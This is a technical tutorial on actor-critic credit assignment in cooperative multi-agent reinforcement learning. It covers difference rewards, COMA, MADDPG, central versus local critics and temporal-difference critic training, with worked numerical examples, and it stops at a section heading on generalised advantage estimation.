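# Actor-critic credit assignment in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

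## Why a shared reward is hard for several agents to learn from

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents to act as a team through trial and error. A single agent in ordinary reinforcement learning tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In the cooperative case, every agent receives the same reward, based on what the team did as a whole. Examples include packet routing in computer networks, traffic-light control and the coordination of autonomous vehicles.

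A designer could give each agent its own reward instead of a shared one. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017), which introduced the COMA method, observes that such individual rewards are often unavailable and often fail to encourage agents to make sacrifices for the team. A shared reward removes that conflict of interest, but it does not show how much each agent's action contributed. Working this out is the problem of credit assignment. Actor-critic methods approach it with two kinds of neural network: an actor for each agent, which selects actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and is used only during training.

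### The cooperative task

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) gives the standard definition of the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the usual formal model for this setting. At each time step the environment is in a state s, which the agents generally cannot observe in full. Each agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and these actions together form the joint action a. The state and joint action determine the shared reward r(s, a) and the probabilities of the next state s′. Each agent then receives its own observation oᵢ, with probabilities that depend on the new state and the joint action. The process continues for a fixed number of steps or indefinitely. If it continues indefinitely, a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, shrinks later rewards so that their sum stays finite.

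A single observation rarely gives an agent enough information to act on. For example, a robot may no longer detect an obstacle it passed two steps ago. Each agent therefore keeps a history hᵢ of its own past actions and observations, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after that history. The agents draw their actions separately, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

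Solving such a task exactly is infeasible except in tiny cases. Amato describes the worst-case difficulty as NEXP-complete, which means essentially doubly exponential. The difficulty comes from how quickly the number of joint policies grows with the number of steps. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face 7 different observation histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384. Over five steps, there are 31 histories per agent and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. Practical methods instead start from arbitrary policies and improve them gradually.

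### Returns, values and two robots

To improve a policy one needs a measure of how good it is. The return from time t is the discounted sum of rewards from then on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Three further quantities build on it. The value V(s) is the return that the team can expect from state s if all agents follow their current policies. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the team first takes the joint action a and follows its policies afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and it measures how much better a joint action is than what the team would do on average. (Where agents cannot observe the state, the exact definitions put the joint history, i.e. the list of all agents' histories, in place of s.)

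A single decision by two robots is enough to show how these work. Each robot chooses Lift or Wait without knowing what the other will choose. The team's value for each combination is:

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 4 | 2 |

In shorthand, with robot 1's action first, LL is worth 10, LW 0, WL 4 and WW 2. Suppose that robot 1 currently lifts with probability 0.5 and robot 2 with probability 0.8. The team then expects

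V = 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.8.

The joint action LL has an advantage of 4.2, and WL has an advantage of 4 − 5.8 = −1.8.

### From values to policy updates

An actor is a network with adjustable parameters θ, and learning means changing θ so that the expected return J rises. For a single decision J is the sum over all actions of π(a)Q(a), and only the probabilities π(a) depend on θ. The gradient of J, which is the direction of steepest increase, is therefore the sum of Q(a)∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇log π(a), this can also take the form of an average over actions that the policy itself draws:

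∇J = E[ Q(a) ∇log π(a) ]

Agents can estimate an average of this kind simply by acting. Each sampled action becomes more probable in proportion to its value, or less probable if that value is negative. The policy gradient theorem extends the result to tasks with many steps. The expression keeps its form, with each state weighted by how often the current policy reaches it. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, replaces Q with the observed return.

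For a team, the logarithm turns the product of the agents' probabilities into a sum, and agent i's parameters θᵢ appear in only one term of it. The gradient for agent i is

gᵢ = E[ Q(s, a) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ].

If every agent follows its own gᵢ at the same time and on the same data, the team follows the gradient of the joint policy. Amato credits this result to Peshkin and colleagues (2000). Splitting the policy among separate agents therefore does not by itself point learning in the wrong direction.

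Raw values make for very noisy updates, however. Of the robots' four outcomes three are positive and none is negative, so almost every sample raises the probability of whatever the robots happened to do, and the better actions win only because larger values push harder over many samples. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline b from Q. This leaves the mean gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on agent i's own action. To see why, hold everything else fixed and average the baseline's contribution over the actions of agent i:

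Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) b ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b Σ ∇πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline b may depend on the state. It may also depend on the teammates' actions, a₋ᵢ, if the agents choose their actions independently given their histories. If a teammate's action carried information about aᵢ beyond what the histories provide, b could no longer be factored out of the sum.

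The most common baseline is V(s), which turns Q − b into the advantage. Neither Q nor V is known in practice, so the critic estimates one or both from experience. Many methods estimate only V and use the temporal-difference error (the reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state, minus the value estimate of the current state) as a sample of the advantage.

When the robots play WL, robot 1 waits while robot 2 lifts. In the simplest actor-critic scheme for a team, the critic computes one shared advantage, here −1.8, and both actors use it. This correctly makes robot 1 less likely to wait, since lifting would have raised the team's value from 4 to 10. But it also makes robot 2 less likely to lift, even though lifting was the better choice given what robot 1 did. If robot 2 had waited too, the value would have fallen to 2.

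In this example, the critic's value of 5.8 is exactly the team's expected value, and the update is unbiased. When robot 2 lifts, it receives 4.2 half of the time and −1.8 the other half, an average of 1.2, while its Wait averages −4.8. Given enough samples, robot 2 will learn to lift. But half of the individual updates after it lifts discourage it from lifting, entirely because of what the other robot did. Foerster and colleagues make the same point about larger teams, where the other agents explore while one agent learns, and their exploration affects its gradient.

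### Credit over time and credit among agents

The robots face one decision, so the only question is which of them earned the result. Most tasks also raise the question of which earlier actions earned it. If a load falls at step 50 because of a bad grip at step 10, learning has to connect the reward with an action forty steps earlier. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino calls assigning credit over time temporal credit assignment and assigning it among agents structural credit assignment, and notes that researchers have traditionally treated them as different problems with different solutions. The abstract of *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* lists temporal-difference methods such as Q-learning as solutions to the temporal problem and custom reward functions as solutions to the structural one.

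A shared reward mixes the temporal and structural signals. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, argue that this makes credit assignment hardest in fully cooperative tasks, because the entangled signals disturb both the value estimates and the policy updates. A reward that arrives late could reflect any agent's action at any earlier step. Some recent work therefore handles both problems at once. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a learned model that divides the single reward at the end of an episode first among the time steps and then among the agents. More commonly, actor-critic methods use the critic to assign credit over time and a separate method to assign it among agents. The −1.8 illustrates why they need a separate method, since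 even a perfect estimate of V doesn't distinguish one robot's contribution from another's.

### Training together, acting alone

The information such a device can use depends on what the agents may share, and when. At one extreme, a central controller receives every agent's observations and selects the joint action. This turns the team into a single agent, but it requires fast, reliable communication for as long as the system runs. The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

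Most work follows a compromise called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where the algorithm can use all observations and actions and perhaps the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato traces the idea to the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs and, further back, to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, and remarks that to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it. Actor-critic methods suit this arrangement well because only the actors have to run on the finished system. The critic is discarded after training, so it can use any information available during training.

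The simplest alternative is independent actor-critic, which uses no central information and which Foerster and colleagues compared with COMA. Each agent has an actor πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) and a local critic whose input is only the agent's own history, or that history and its own action. At each step the agent acts, receives the shared reward and its next observation, computes a temporal-difference error from its local critic, and uses this error to update both networks. In practice the agents often share one set of network parameters, with an identifying number as an extra input so that they can still behave differently. Amato notes that if all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same experience, such methods converge under standard assumptions to a local optimum, i.e. to policies that no small change can improve.

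How much a local critic helps robot 2 depends on what it estimates. If it estimates only the value of the robot's situation, that value settles at 5.8, and robot 2 again gets an advantage of −1.8 after WL. If it estimates a value for each of the robot's own actions, it learns 7 for Lift (the average of 10 and 4) and 1 for Wait. Lift then always receives an advantage of 1.2. This has the right sign, but it is an average over robot 1's behavior, and robot 1 is learning too. If robot 1 starts to lift only one time in ten, the correct values become 4.6 for Lift and 1.8 for Wait, and the critic has to relearn them from rewards that have shifted without any visible cause. Foerster and colleagues add that agents which share no information in training find it difficult to learn strategies that depend on interaction, or to estimate their own contribution to the team's reward.

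### Difference rewards

An older line of work changes the reward instead of the learning algorithm. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer asked what payoff each learning program in a large group should maximise so that the whole group does well. They wanted each agent's payoff to be aligned with the team's reward, so that any change of action that raises one also raises the other, and to depend mostly on the agent's own action. Giving every agent the team reward meets the first requirement but not the second. Each agent then has what Wolpert and Tumer call a "signal-to-noise" problem, which grows with the team. They compare it to stock options, which usually motivate employees better in a small company than in a large one, where nobody can detect their own effect on the share price.

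Their answer is to subtract from the team reward something that the agent cannot influence. In the notation of later work, the difference reward for agent i is

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)).

The second term is the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ while the others acted as they did. Since this term does not depend on aᵢ, switching to an action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward by the same amount. Much of the teammates' contribution appears in both terms and cancels.

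Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on a problem in which each player picks a night of the week to visit a bar, and a night is enjoyable only if neither too few nor too many people come. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that total enjoyment is 40 when a certain player comes on a crowded Friday and would have been 43 without that player. The difference of −3 shows that coming was a bad decision, which is hard to tell from the team reward of 40 alone. With "stay away" as the default, the payoff measures what the agent's presence is worth. An earlier paper, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, likens it to the change in the team's utility had the agent "never existed" and names it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film. Wolpert and Tumer report that in their previous experiments on the bar problem, it could outperform the plain team reward by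 orders of magnitude.

The method first requires a way to find out what the reward would have been if an agent had acted differently. If the designers know the reward function, they can evaluate it again. Otherwise they need a simulator that they can reset to the same state, and one extra run per agent at every step. Foerster and colleagues point out that StarCraft, their test environment, does not permit this, and neither does the real world. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to predict the reward from the state and the joint action. This is ordinary regression on observed rewards, so it avoids the difficulty of learning Q, where the training targets contain estimates that keep changing. However, the number of joint actions still grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the network has to predict rewards for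 combinations that the team may rarely have tried.

The designer also has to choose the default. If the bar player's default had been Saturday instead of staying at home, the total might have been 41 and the difference −1. Both choices keep the payoff aligned, but they do not filter out the teammates' influence equally well. Wolpert and Tumer found that a default close to the agent's average behaviour usually does much better than removing the agent altogether. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, lists the hand-picked default among the method's main weaknesses, because choosing it takes detailed knowledge of the task and it must change with each task. Huang instead draws the default at random from the agent's past actions and compares critic estimates rather than simulated rewards. In simulated motorway driving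 with two to seven controlled vehicles, this method outperformed COMA and several others.

One can also avoid the choice by averaging over everything the agent might have done. Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility subtracts the expected reward when agent i redraws its action from its current policy:

r(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(bᵢ | hᵢ) r(s, (a₋ᵢ, bᵢ)), summed over the agent's possible actions bᵢ

Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility takes the shared reward and subtracts its average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by the agent's policy. Under approximations they consider usually harmless, they show that it has the best signal-to-noise ratio of the payoffs that subtract a term unaffected by the agent's action. However, the payoff depends on the policy, so when the agent changes its policy to maximise the payoff, the payoff is no longer the right one for the new policy. Wolpert and Tumer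 mostly avoided this problem by going back to fixed default actions. Foerster and colleagues observe that the problem does not arise for policy gradients, because the subtracted average does not depend on the action taken and so contributes zero to the mean gradient. COMA's counterfactual baseline is based on this observation.

A difference reward compares outcomes at only one step, and Tumer and Agogino warned in 2004 that rewards which produce good collaboration at one step may produce poor collaboration later. Castellini and colleagues add up an agent's difference rewards over an episode and treat the subtracted part as a baseline that leaves the mean gradient unchanged. This is correct for a single step but not for several, because the subtracted part then includes rewards in later states that the agent's earlier action helped bring about. If a scout leads its team to a rich site, for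 example, the others may then collect the same reward whatever the scout does next. The scout's later difference rewards are then all zero, so it gets no credit for finding the site. Capturing such delayed effects requires comparing expected returns instead of immediate rewards, using a value network whose input covers the whole team.

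## Choosing what the central value network sees

A central critic's input covers the whole team. The critic can predict the value V or the action value Q from the state, the joint history or both, and the agents can share one critic or have one each. In all these forms, Amato notes, the critic estimates the value of the agents' current policies, in which each agent acts on its own history, rather than the value a central controller could achieve with all the information.

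### Predicting V or Q

A V critic takes the joint history h and outputs one number. For the two robots that number is 5.8, whatever they do next, and both actors receive the same advantage. MAPPO, a widely used method, uses a V critic. Individual credit depends on what the team would have earned if one robot had acted differently, which a V critic cannot estimate directly. Estimating that would require a simulator or a learned model, as with difference rewards, and the simulator or model would have to predict the next situation as well as the reward.

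A Q critic also takes the joint action as input, so it needs no simulator to evaluate alternatives. After WL, it can provide values for LL and WW as well as the 4 for WL. But in the simplest algorithm Amato describes, every actor scales its update by the same Q(h, a), here 4, so neither robot gets individual credit. COMA adds a separate step that compares the value of the action taken with the values of the alternatives.

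Q is also harder to learn than V because the critic must estimate a value for every joint action in each situation, rather than one value per situation. The team has hardly ever tried many of those joint actions, and errors in the estimated values directly affect the comparison.

### Keeping the output layer small

A network with one output per action computes all the action values in a single pass, which is convenient when there are few actions. This soon becomes impractical for joint actions, because n agents with |U| actions each require |U|ⁿ outputs. Five agents with ten actions each require 100,000 outputs, and a sixth agent raises the number to a million.

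COMA's critic avoids this by treating the teammates' actions as input. The network receives them together with the joint observation and a number that identifies agent i, and it has one output for each of agent i's own actions. That makes |U| outputs, or ten in the example. One pass gives the values of all ten actions with the teammates' actions held fixed, which is exactly what the comparison requires. Five passes, one per agent, produce 50 values. (A network could also take the whole joint action as input and have a single output, but it would then need ten passes per agent.)

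The smaller output layer saves memory and computation, but there are still 100,000 joint actions to evaluate. Each step of experience shows the result of only one of them, so the network has to generalise to the rest. Factored critics, which compute the team's value from separate values for each agent, restrict the form of Q to make this generalisation easier.

### One critic or one for each agent

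MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017 at about the same time as COMA, trains a separate central critic for each agent because it also covers competitive tasks. A situation that is good for a predator is bad for its prey, so they need separate value estimates. With a shared reward, critics that have the same input would all estimate the same quantity, and Amato presents the cooperative version of MADDPG with one critic for the team.

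MADDPG handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, for which no network could have one output per action. Each actor μᵢ outputs an action instead of probabilities, and the critic takes all the agents' actions as input. In Amato's version, which uses histories where the original used only the latest observation, the gradient for agent i is

E[ ∇μᵢ(hᵢ) · ∂Q(h, a)/∂aᵢ ], evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(hᵢ).

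The second factor is the change in the team's value when agent i's action shifts slightly and the other actions stay fixed. The first factor converts this into a change in the actor's parameters. If the value would rise if one car braked a little harder while the others held their speed, the update makes that car brake harder. Each agent therefore gets individual credit for small changes in its action. Amato adds that MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, but that many of them still use its central critic.

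### More information, same average update

The MADDPG paper argued that giving the critic extra information makes learning easier and helps agents coordinate. Later papers suggested that central critics speed up training, stabilise it or reduce variance. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) found that these claims rested on intuition, and compared central critics with local ones in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

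Their main result is that both kinds of critic give the actors the same expected gradient. It rests on some strong assumptions. The critics must have converged to the exact values of the current policies, and both kinds must use histories rather than the state. The 2021 proof also cuts histories to a fixed length, a restriction that Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2023), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, later removed. Under these conditions the local value is an average of the central one:

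Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The average is over everything agent i does not know, namely its teammates' histories and actions. The term ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which multiplies the value in the policy gradient, depends only on what agent i does know. The mean gradient is therefore the same whether the critic averages over the teammates beforehand or the actor does so over many updates. When robot 2 lifts, an exact local critic always gives 7, while a central Q critic gives 10 half the time and 4 the other half. Subtracting a valid baseline also leaves the mean gradient unchanged, so with an exact critic, COMA's counterfactual baseline can change only the noise around the average direction of learning.

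A consequence is that a central critic does not rescue agents from poor forms of cooperation. The 2021 and 2023 papers both illustrate this with the Climb Game, a single decision with three actions per agent:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

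The best outcome is for both to play A. But if agent 2 still chooses at random, agent 1 can expect −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so it learns to play C. A central critic quickly learns that AA is worth 11, yet agent 1's updates for A still average 11, −30 and 0. Over 50 runs per method, teams with either kind of critic settled on CC, worth 5, while a central controller found AA. (CC isn't even stable on paper, since agent 2 could gain a point by switching to B. Presumably its policy had by then become too one-sided to try B often.)

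### Why a central critic can add noise

The same argument shows that a central critic makes the individual updates at least as noisy. For each parameter of agent i's actor, and leaving aside a constant factor, the gradient's variance with a central critic exceeds the variance with a local critic by

E[ Var( Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ) · (∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ))² ],

which cannot be negative. For robot 2's Lift, the central values of 10 and 4 have a variance of 9, and the local value of 7 has none.

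Here the noise comes from the teammate's action, but it can also come from what teammates have observed. Lyu and colleagues describe a game in which each of two agents receives a random binary observation and has to guess the other's. The team gets 10 if both guess right, −10 if both guess wrong and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can do better than chance, so an exact local critic gives 0 every time. A central critic knows both observations, so it gives 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Its values have a variance of 50, and neither agent could use any of that variation to guess better.

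In practice no critic is exact. A local critic has to relearn its averages whenever the teammates change, while a central critic can attribute more of the variation in rewards to its causes and adapt faster. Lyu and colleagues therefore describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which local critics tend to have larger errors but give steadier updates than central critics. The usual claim is still partly true, because the extra information can make the critic easier to train, but this does not mean the actors learn more steadily.

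Their experiments, mostly with 20 runs per method, found little difference between central and local critics in most tasks, including predator-and-prey games, box pushing and three easy StarCraft battles. Where the results differed, local critics usually did better. In Dec-Tiger, for example, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. They can listen, which gives the team a reward of −2 per step, and each then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The reward is 20 if they open the safe door together, −50 if they open the tiger's door together, and −100 if they open different doors. Teams with a central critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door at once, which earns −15 on average. Teams with local critics did better. In a maze where the agents earn 1 point for each new cell they clean, the best plan is to split up, but with a central critic both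 agents took the longer path.

In another task, two agents had to reach a moving target at the same moment. As the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12 cells, the central critic fell behind the local ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of teammates' histories. But a larger grid also gives the central critic many more combinations to learn, so the experiment cannot fully separate noise in the updates from errors in the critic. In a fourth task, the agents could push a box to a near goal for 10 points or a far one for 100. Both kinds of critic led them to the near goal, as the theory would suggest.

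### Using the state instead of histories

Many central critics take the state as input and leave out the histories, because a state is often short and exact, while a history grows at every step and may consist largely of outdated observations. But Lyu, Baisero and colleagues show in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that if the agents cannot observe the state, such a critic can move the actors' policies in the wrong direction even after it has learned its values perfectly.

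The reason is that the team can be in the same state with very different knowledge. The value of a state is an average over all the histories with which the team might find itself there:

Q(s, a) = Σ ρ(h | s) Q(h, s, a), summed over joint histories h

Here ρ(h | s) is the share of visits to s on which the team has history h. A correct actor update requires the value for the team's actual history. Averaging Q(s, a) over the states possible after that history does not recover this value, because each Q(s, a) already mixes in other histories. For example, two histories can imply the same distribution over states but lead the agents to act differently later. Their true values can then differ, even though the average of Q(s, a) is the same for both.

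In Dec-Tiger, the state is just the tiger's location. Lyu and colleagues work out the values for two agents that each listen twice and then open whichever door seems safer. Before anyone has listened, the true value of listening is −16.175. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, it is there with probability 0.999, and opening the right-hand door together is worth 19.93 on average. Listening once more would give a reward of −2 and would not change which door they open, so its value is about 18. An exact state critic gives listening a value of −18.175 in both cases and for both locations of the tiger. Listening improves what the agents know but does not change the state, so the critic's values cannot reflect the benefit of that information.

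A state critic introduces no bias if the agents can observe the state, or if each state always produces the same observations and the agents act only on the latest observation. Lyu and colleagues point out that a state value is also safe as a baseline when the rest of the estimate is the observed return. This doesn't hold for a temporal-difference error, because the value of the next state is then part of the estimate of Q.

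Giving the critic the state can add noise even when it adds no bias. For example, suppose a barista has to serve coffee or tea without knowing which the customer wants, and earns 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. If the two preferences are equally likely, serving tea is worth 0 given what the barista knows. A state critic gives 1 or −1, depending on the customer's hidden preference.

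A critic that takes both the joint history and the state avoids the bias. Averaging Q(h, s, a) over the possible states gives exactly Q(h, a), since no other histories enter the calculation. In theory, its updates have at least as much variance as those of a joint-history critic, which have at least as much as those of a local critic; all three are unbiased. Lyu and colleagues still recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task because it is usually easier to train and does well in practice.

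Their experiments give this advice reasonable support. In the 2022 tests, the combined critic did best in Dec-Tiger, a box-pushing task and the cleaning maze, even though the researchers had tuned its settings for the history critic. It also did clearly better, especially late in training, in a predator-and-prey game where each predator could detect others only within a limited radius. StarCraft was the main exception. Lyu and colleagues tested COMA with different critics in five scenarios, and the state critic did best in most of them. An agent there cannot observe distant units, but those units rarely affect what it should do, so the history mostly adds irrelevant information. This helps explain why state critics became standard, since researchers tested them on benchmarks that seldom require agents to gather information. In the two-goal box task, the state critic even led the agents to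 the far goal, which Lyu and colleagues treat as a lucky effect of its bias.

Giving the critic more input does not always improve performance. Amato reports that the strongest version of MAPPO in its original tests used a critic whose input researchers had limited by hand to features relevant to the task. However, it is difficult to know in advance which features are relevant.

### Teammates that the algorithm does not control

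In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, unlike the settings discussed so far, the learning algorithm trains only some members of the team. The others follow fixed policies that the trained agents do not know, and their number and behaviour change between episodes. After training, the trained agents have no access to these teammates' histories. Earlier methods for this problem also left those histories out of the critic.

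In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding the uncontrolled teammates' histories helps by comparing a V critic that takes only the controlled agents' histories with one that takes every agent's. If the value estimates are unbiased, both critics yield an unbiased estimate of the advantage that the controlled agents need. A baseline may use the teammates' histories up to the current step because they do not depend on the action being judged.

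The variance can go either way. Fix the controlled agents' history and action, and let the teammates' histories vary. Let σ_Q and σ_V be the standard deviations of the joint-history values Q and V across those histories, and ρ the correlation between Q and V. Subtracting V changes the variance from σ_Q² to σ_Q² + σ_V² − 2ρσ_Qσ_V. If both critics work with the same estimate of the return, the fuller critic therefore gives the lower variance exactly when

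ρ > σ_V / (2σ_Q).

Teammates who are good for the current policy in general must also be good for the particular action, and V must not vary too much compared with Q.

McAlinden and colleagues give an example with two controlled agents and four others. Each agent plays 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward of 1 if all six actions match. In each episode, the four others either mostly play 0, each with probability 0.9, or mostly play 1, each with probability 0.75. The controlled pair plays 00 with probability 0.8 and 11 otherwise. Its expected reward per step is 0.525 with the first kind of teammates and 0.067 with the second, or 0.296 overall. When the pair plays 00, the narrower critic's one-step advantage estimate is the reward minus 0.296. The fuller critic can identify the kind of teammates from their past actions, so it subtracts 0.525 or 0.067 instead. Both estimates average 0.034, but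 the fuller critic reduces the variance from 0.221 to 0.124.

More input meant more noise in the earlier result but less noise here because the actors receive different signals. Lyu and colleagues assume that an exact Q critic supplies the value of the action, so a critic with less input has already averaged over the teammates. In this game, an exact Q and V based only on the pair's own history would give an advantage of 0.034 with no variance. McAlinden and colleagues instead estimate advantages from rewards the team has received. Those rewards vary with the teammates whatever the critic's input, and a baseline that includes the teammates' histories can remove some of that variation. Methods such as MAPPO also estimate advantages from received rewards, so the 2021 theorem does not show that a central V critic must make their updates noisier.

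The fuller critic's benefit depends on the policy. If the pair plays 00 only one time in five, the fuller critic's baseline is higher for teammates who mostly play 1, and 00 almost always fails with those teammates. The variance for 00 then rises to about 0.265, compared with 0.221 with the narrower critic. McAlinden and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the fuller critic still does better on average because it helps most with the actions the policy chooses most often.

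Their experiments with two existing methods, MAT and POAM, mostly favour the fuller critic. In a game where agents must cooperate to hunt stags, MAT received more reward with the fuller critic alongside all four types of unfamiliar teammate, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. In a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, the fuller critic increased POAM's reward by between 0.54 and 1.00 with each of five types of teammate, all significant at the 1% level, but made no significant difference to MAT's. The tests count every pairing of a trained team with a set of teammates as a separate observation, though many pairings share the same training run, so the statistical significance is probably somewhat overstated.

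## Training the value network with temporal differences

A critic's predictions are arbitrary at first, and it has to learn from the rewards the team collects. One way is to wait until an episode ends and then train the critic to predict the return that followed each step. These returns are correct on average but vary widely because they depend on every agent's later actions. Temporal-difference learning replaces some of the later rewards with the critic's own prediction for a later step.

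### The one-step error

Write Vₜ for the critic's value at step t. The team acts, receives the reward rₜ and reaches a new situation, which the critic values at Vₜ₊₁. The sum rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ is a fresh estimate of what Vₜ was meant to predict, and usually a better one, because it includes a real reward. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the two estimates:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Training moves Vₜ towards the fresh estimate, known as the one-step target.

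Suppose some robots carry a load to a truck in three steps. They receive a reward of 10 for the delivery and nothing before it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The episode ends with the delivery, so the value after the last step is 0.

| Step | Reward | Critic's value | One-step target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 2.2 |
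| Third | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

All three errors are positive, so the critic's estimates were too low. But the first target is only 4.5, while the return from the first step was 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The first target cannot rise until the second value has risen, so the delivery takes several rounds of training to affect the first value.

Setting the last value to 0 is correct only if the task itself has ended. If a time limit had stopped the robots after the second step, a program that treats every stop as the end of the task would use a target of 0 there instead of 7.2. CleanMARL's *Counterfactual Multi-Agent*, which documents an open-source implementation of COMA, includes a variant that corrects the target in such cases.

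A Q critic learns in the same way from the target rₜ + γQ(hₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), where aₜ₊₁ is the joint action the agents take next under their current policies. If the target used the best next action instead, the critic would learn the value of a team that always picks the best joint action, rather than the value of the current team. In the earlier example of two robots that lift or wait, the next value should average 5.8 under the current policies, but the maximum is 10. The formula in CleanMARL's documentation contains a maximum over next actions, so anyone who copies it for COMA should replace the maximum with an average under the current policies.

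### Looking further ahead

The target can include more than one real reward before it falls back on a prediction. The n-step return is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿVₜ₊ₙ.

From the first step of the delivery, the one-step return is 4.5, the two-step return is 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, and the three-step return is the full 8.1. The TD(λ) target is a weighted average of all of them. The n-step return has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and the full return takes whatever weight is left. With λ = 0.8, the weights are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.64, and the target is

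0.2 × 4.5 + 0.16 × 6.48 + 0.64 × 8.1 = 7.12.

Programs get the same number by working backwards from the end of the episode. If Yₜ is the TD(λ) target at step t, then

Yₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)Vₜ₊₁ + λYₜ₊₁].

This gives 10 for the third step, 8.64 for the second and 7.12 for the first.

Changing the example shows the tradeoff in choosing λ. Suppose the delivery earns either 10 or 6 with equal probability. The average is 8, so the critic's value for the third step is now correct, and the true value of the first step is 0.81 × 8 = 6.48. The critic's first two values are still too low.

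| λ | Target if the delivery earns 10 | Target if it earns 6 | Average | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | −1.98 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 7.12 | 5.05 | 6.08 | −0.40 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 4.86 | 6.48 | 0 | 1.62 |

With λ = 0, the target is the same in every episode, but it is wrong because it relies on the critic's low value for the second step. With λ = 1, the target is right on average, though its value in any one episode depends entirely on chance. More episodes would average out the noise but would not remove the bias unless the critic improved. In a team, every agent's later choices add to the noise, so long returns are especially variable.

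### The loss and the target network

The critic's parameters φ change so as to reduce the average squared difference between the target y and the prediction:

L(φ) = E[ (y − V_φ(h))² ]

The program treats y as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the critic could reduce the loss by moving the later prediction towards the earlier one. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, blocks gradients from flowing through the targets of both MAPPO and MADDPG.

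Even so, y changes whenever the critic does. Successive situations often look alike to the network, so an update that raises Vₜ tends to raise Vₜ₊₁ too, and with it the target. A target network slows this feedback. It is an older copy of the critic that supplies the later predictions, while training changes only the current critic. Foerster and colleagues copied the parameters of their central critic into its target network every 150 training steps. The alternative is to move the copy a little after every update:

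φ̄ ← (1 − τ)φ̄ + τφ

Here φ̄ are the target network's parameters and τ is a small number. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) gives this rule for a variant of its method that does use a target network. CleanMARL uses τ = 0.005 by default, so if the critic stopped changing, its target network would need about 138 updates to close half the gap between them.

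A critic trained on full returns needs no target network, because its targets contain no predictions. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) gives a full-return critic loss for MAPPO, the multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change a policy.

### Generalised advantage estimation

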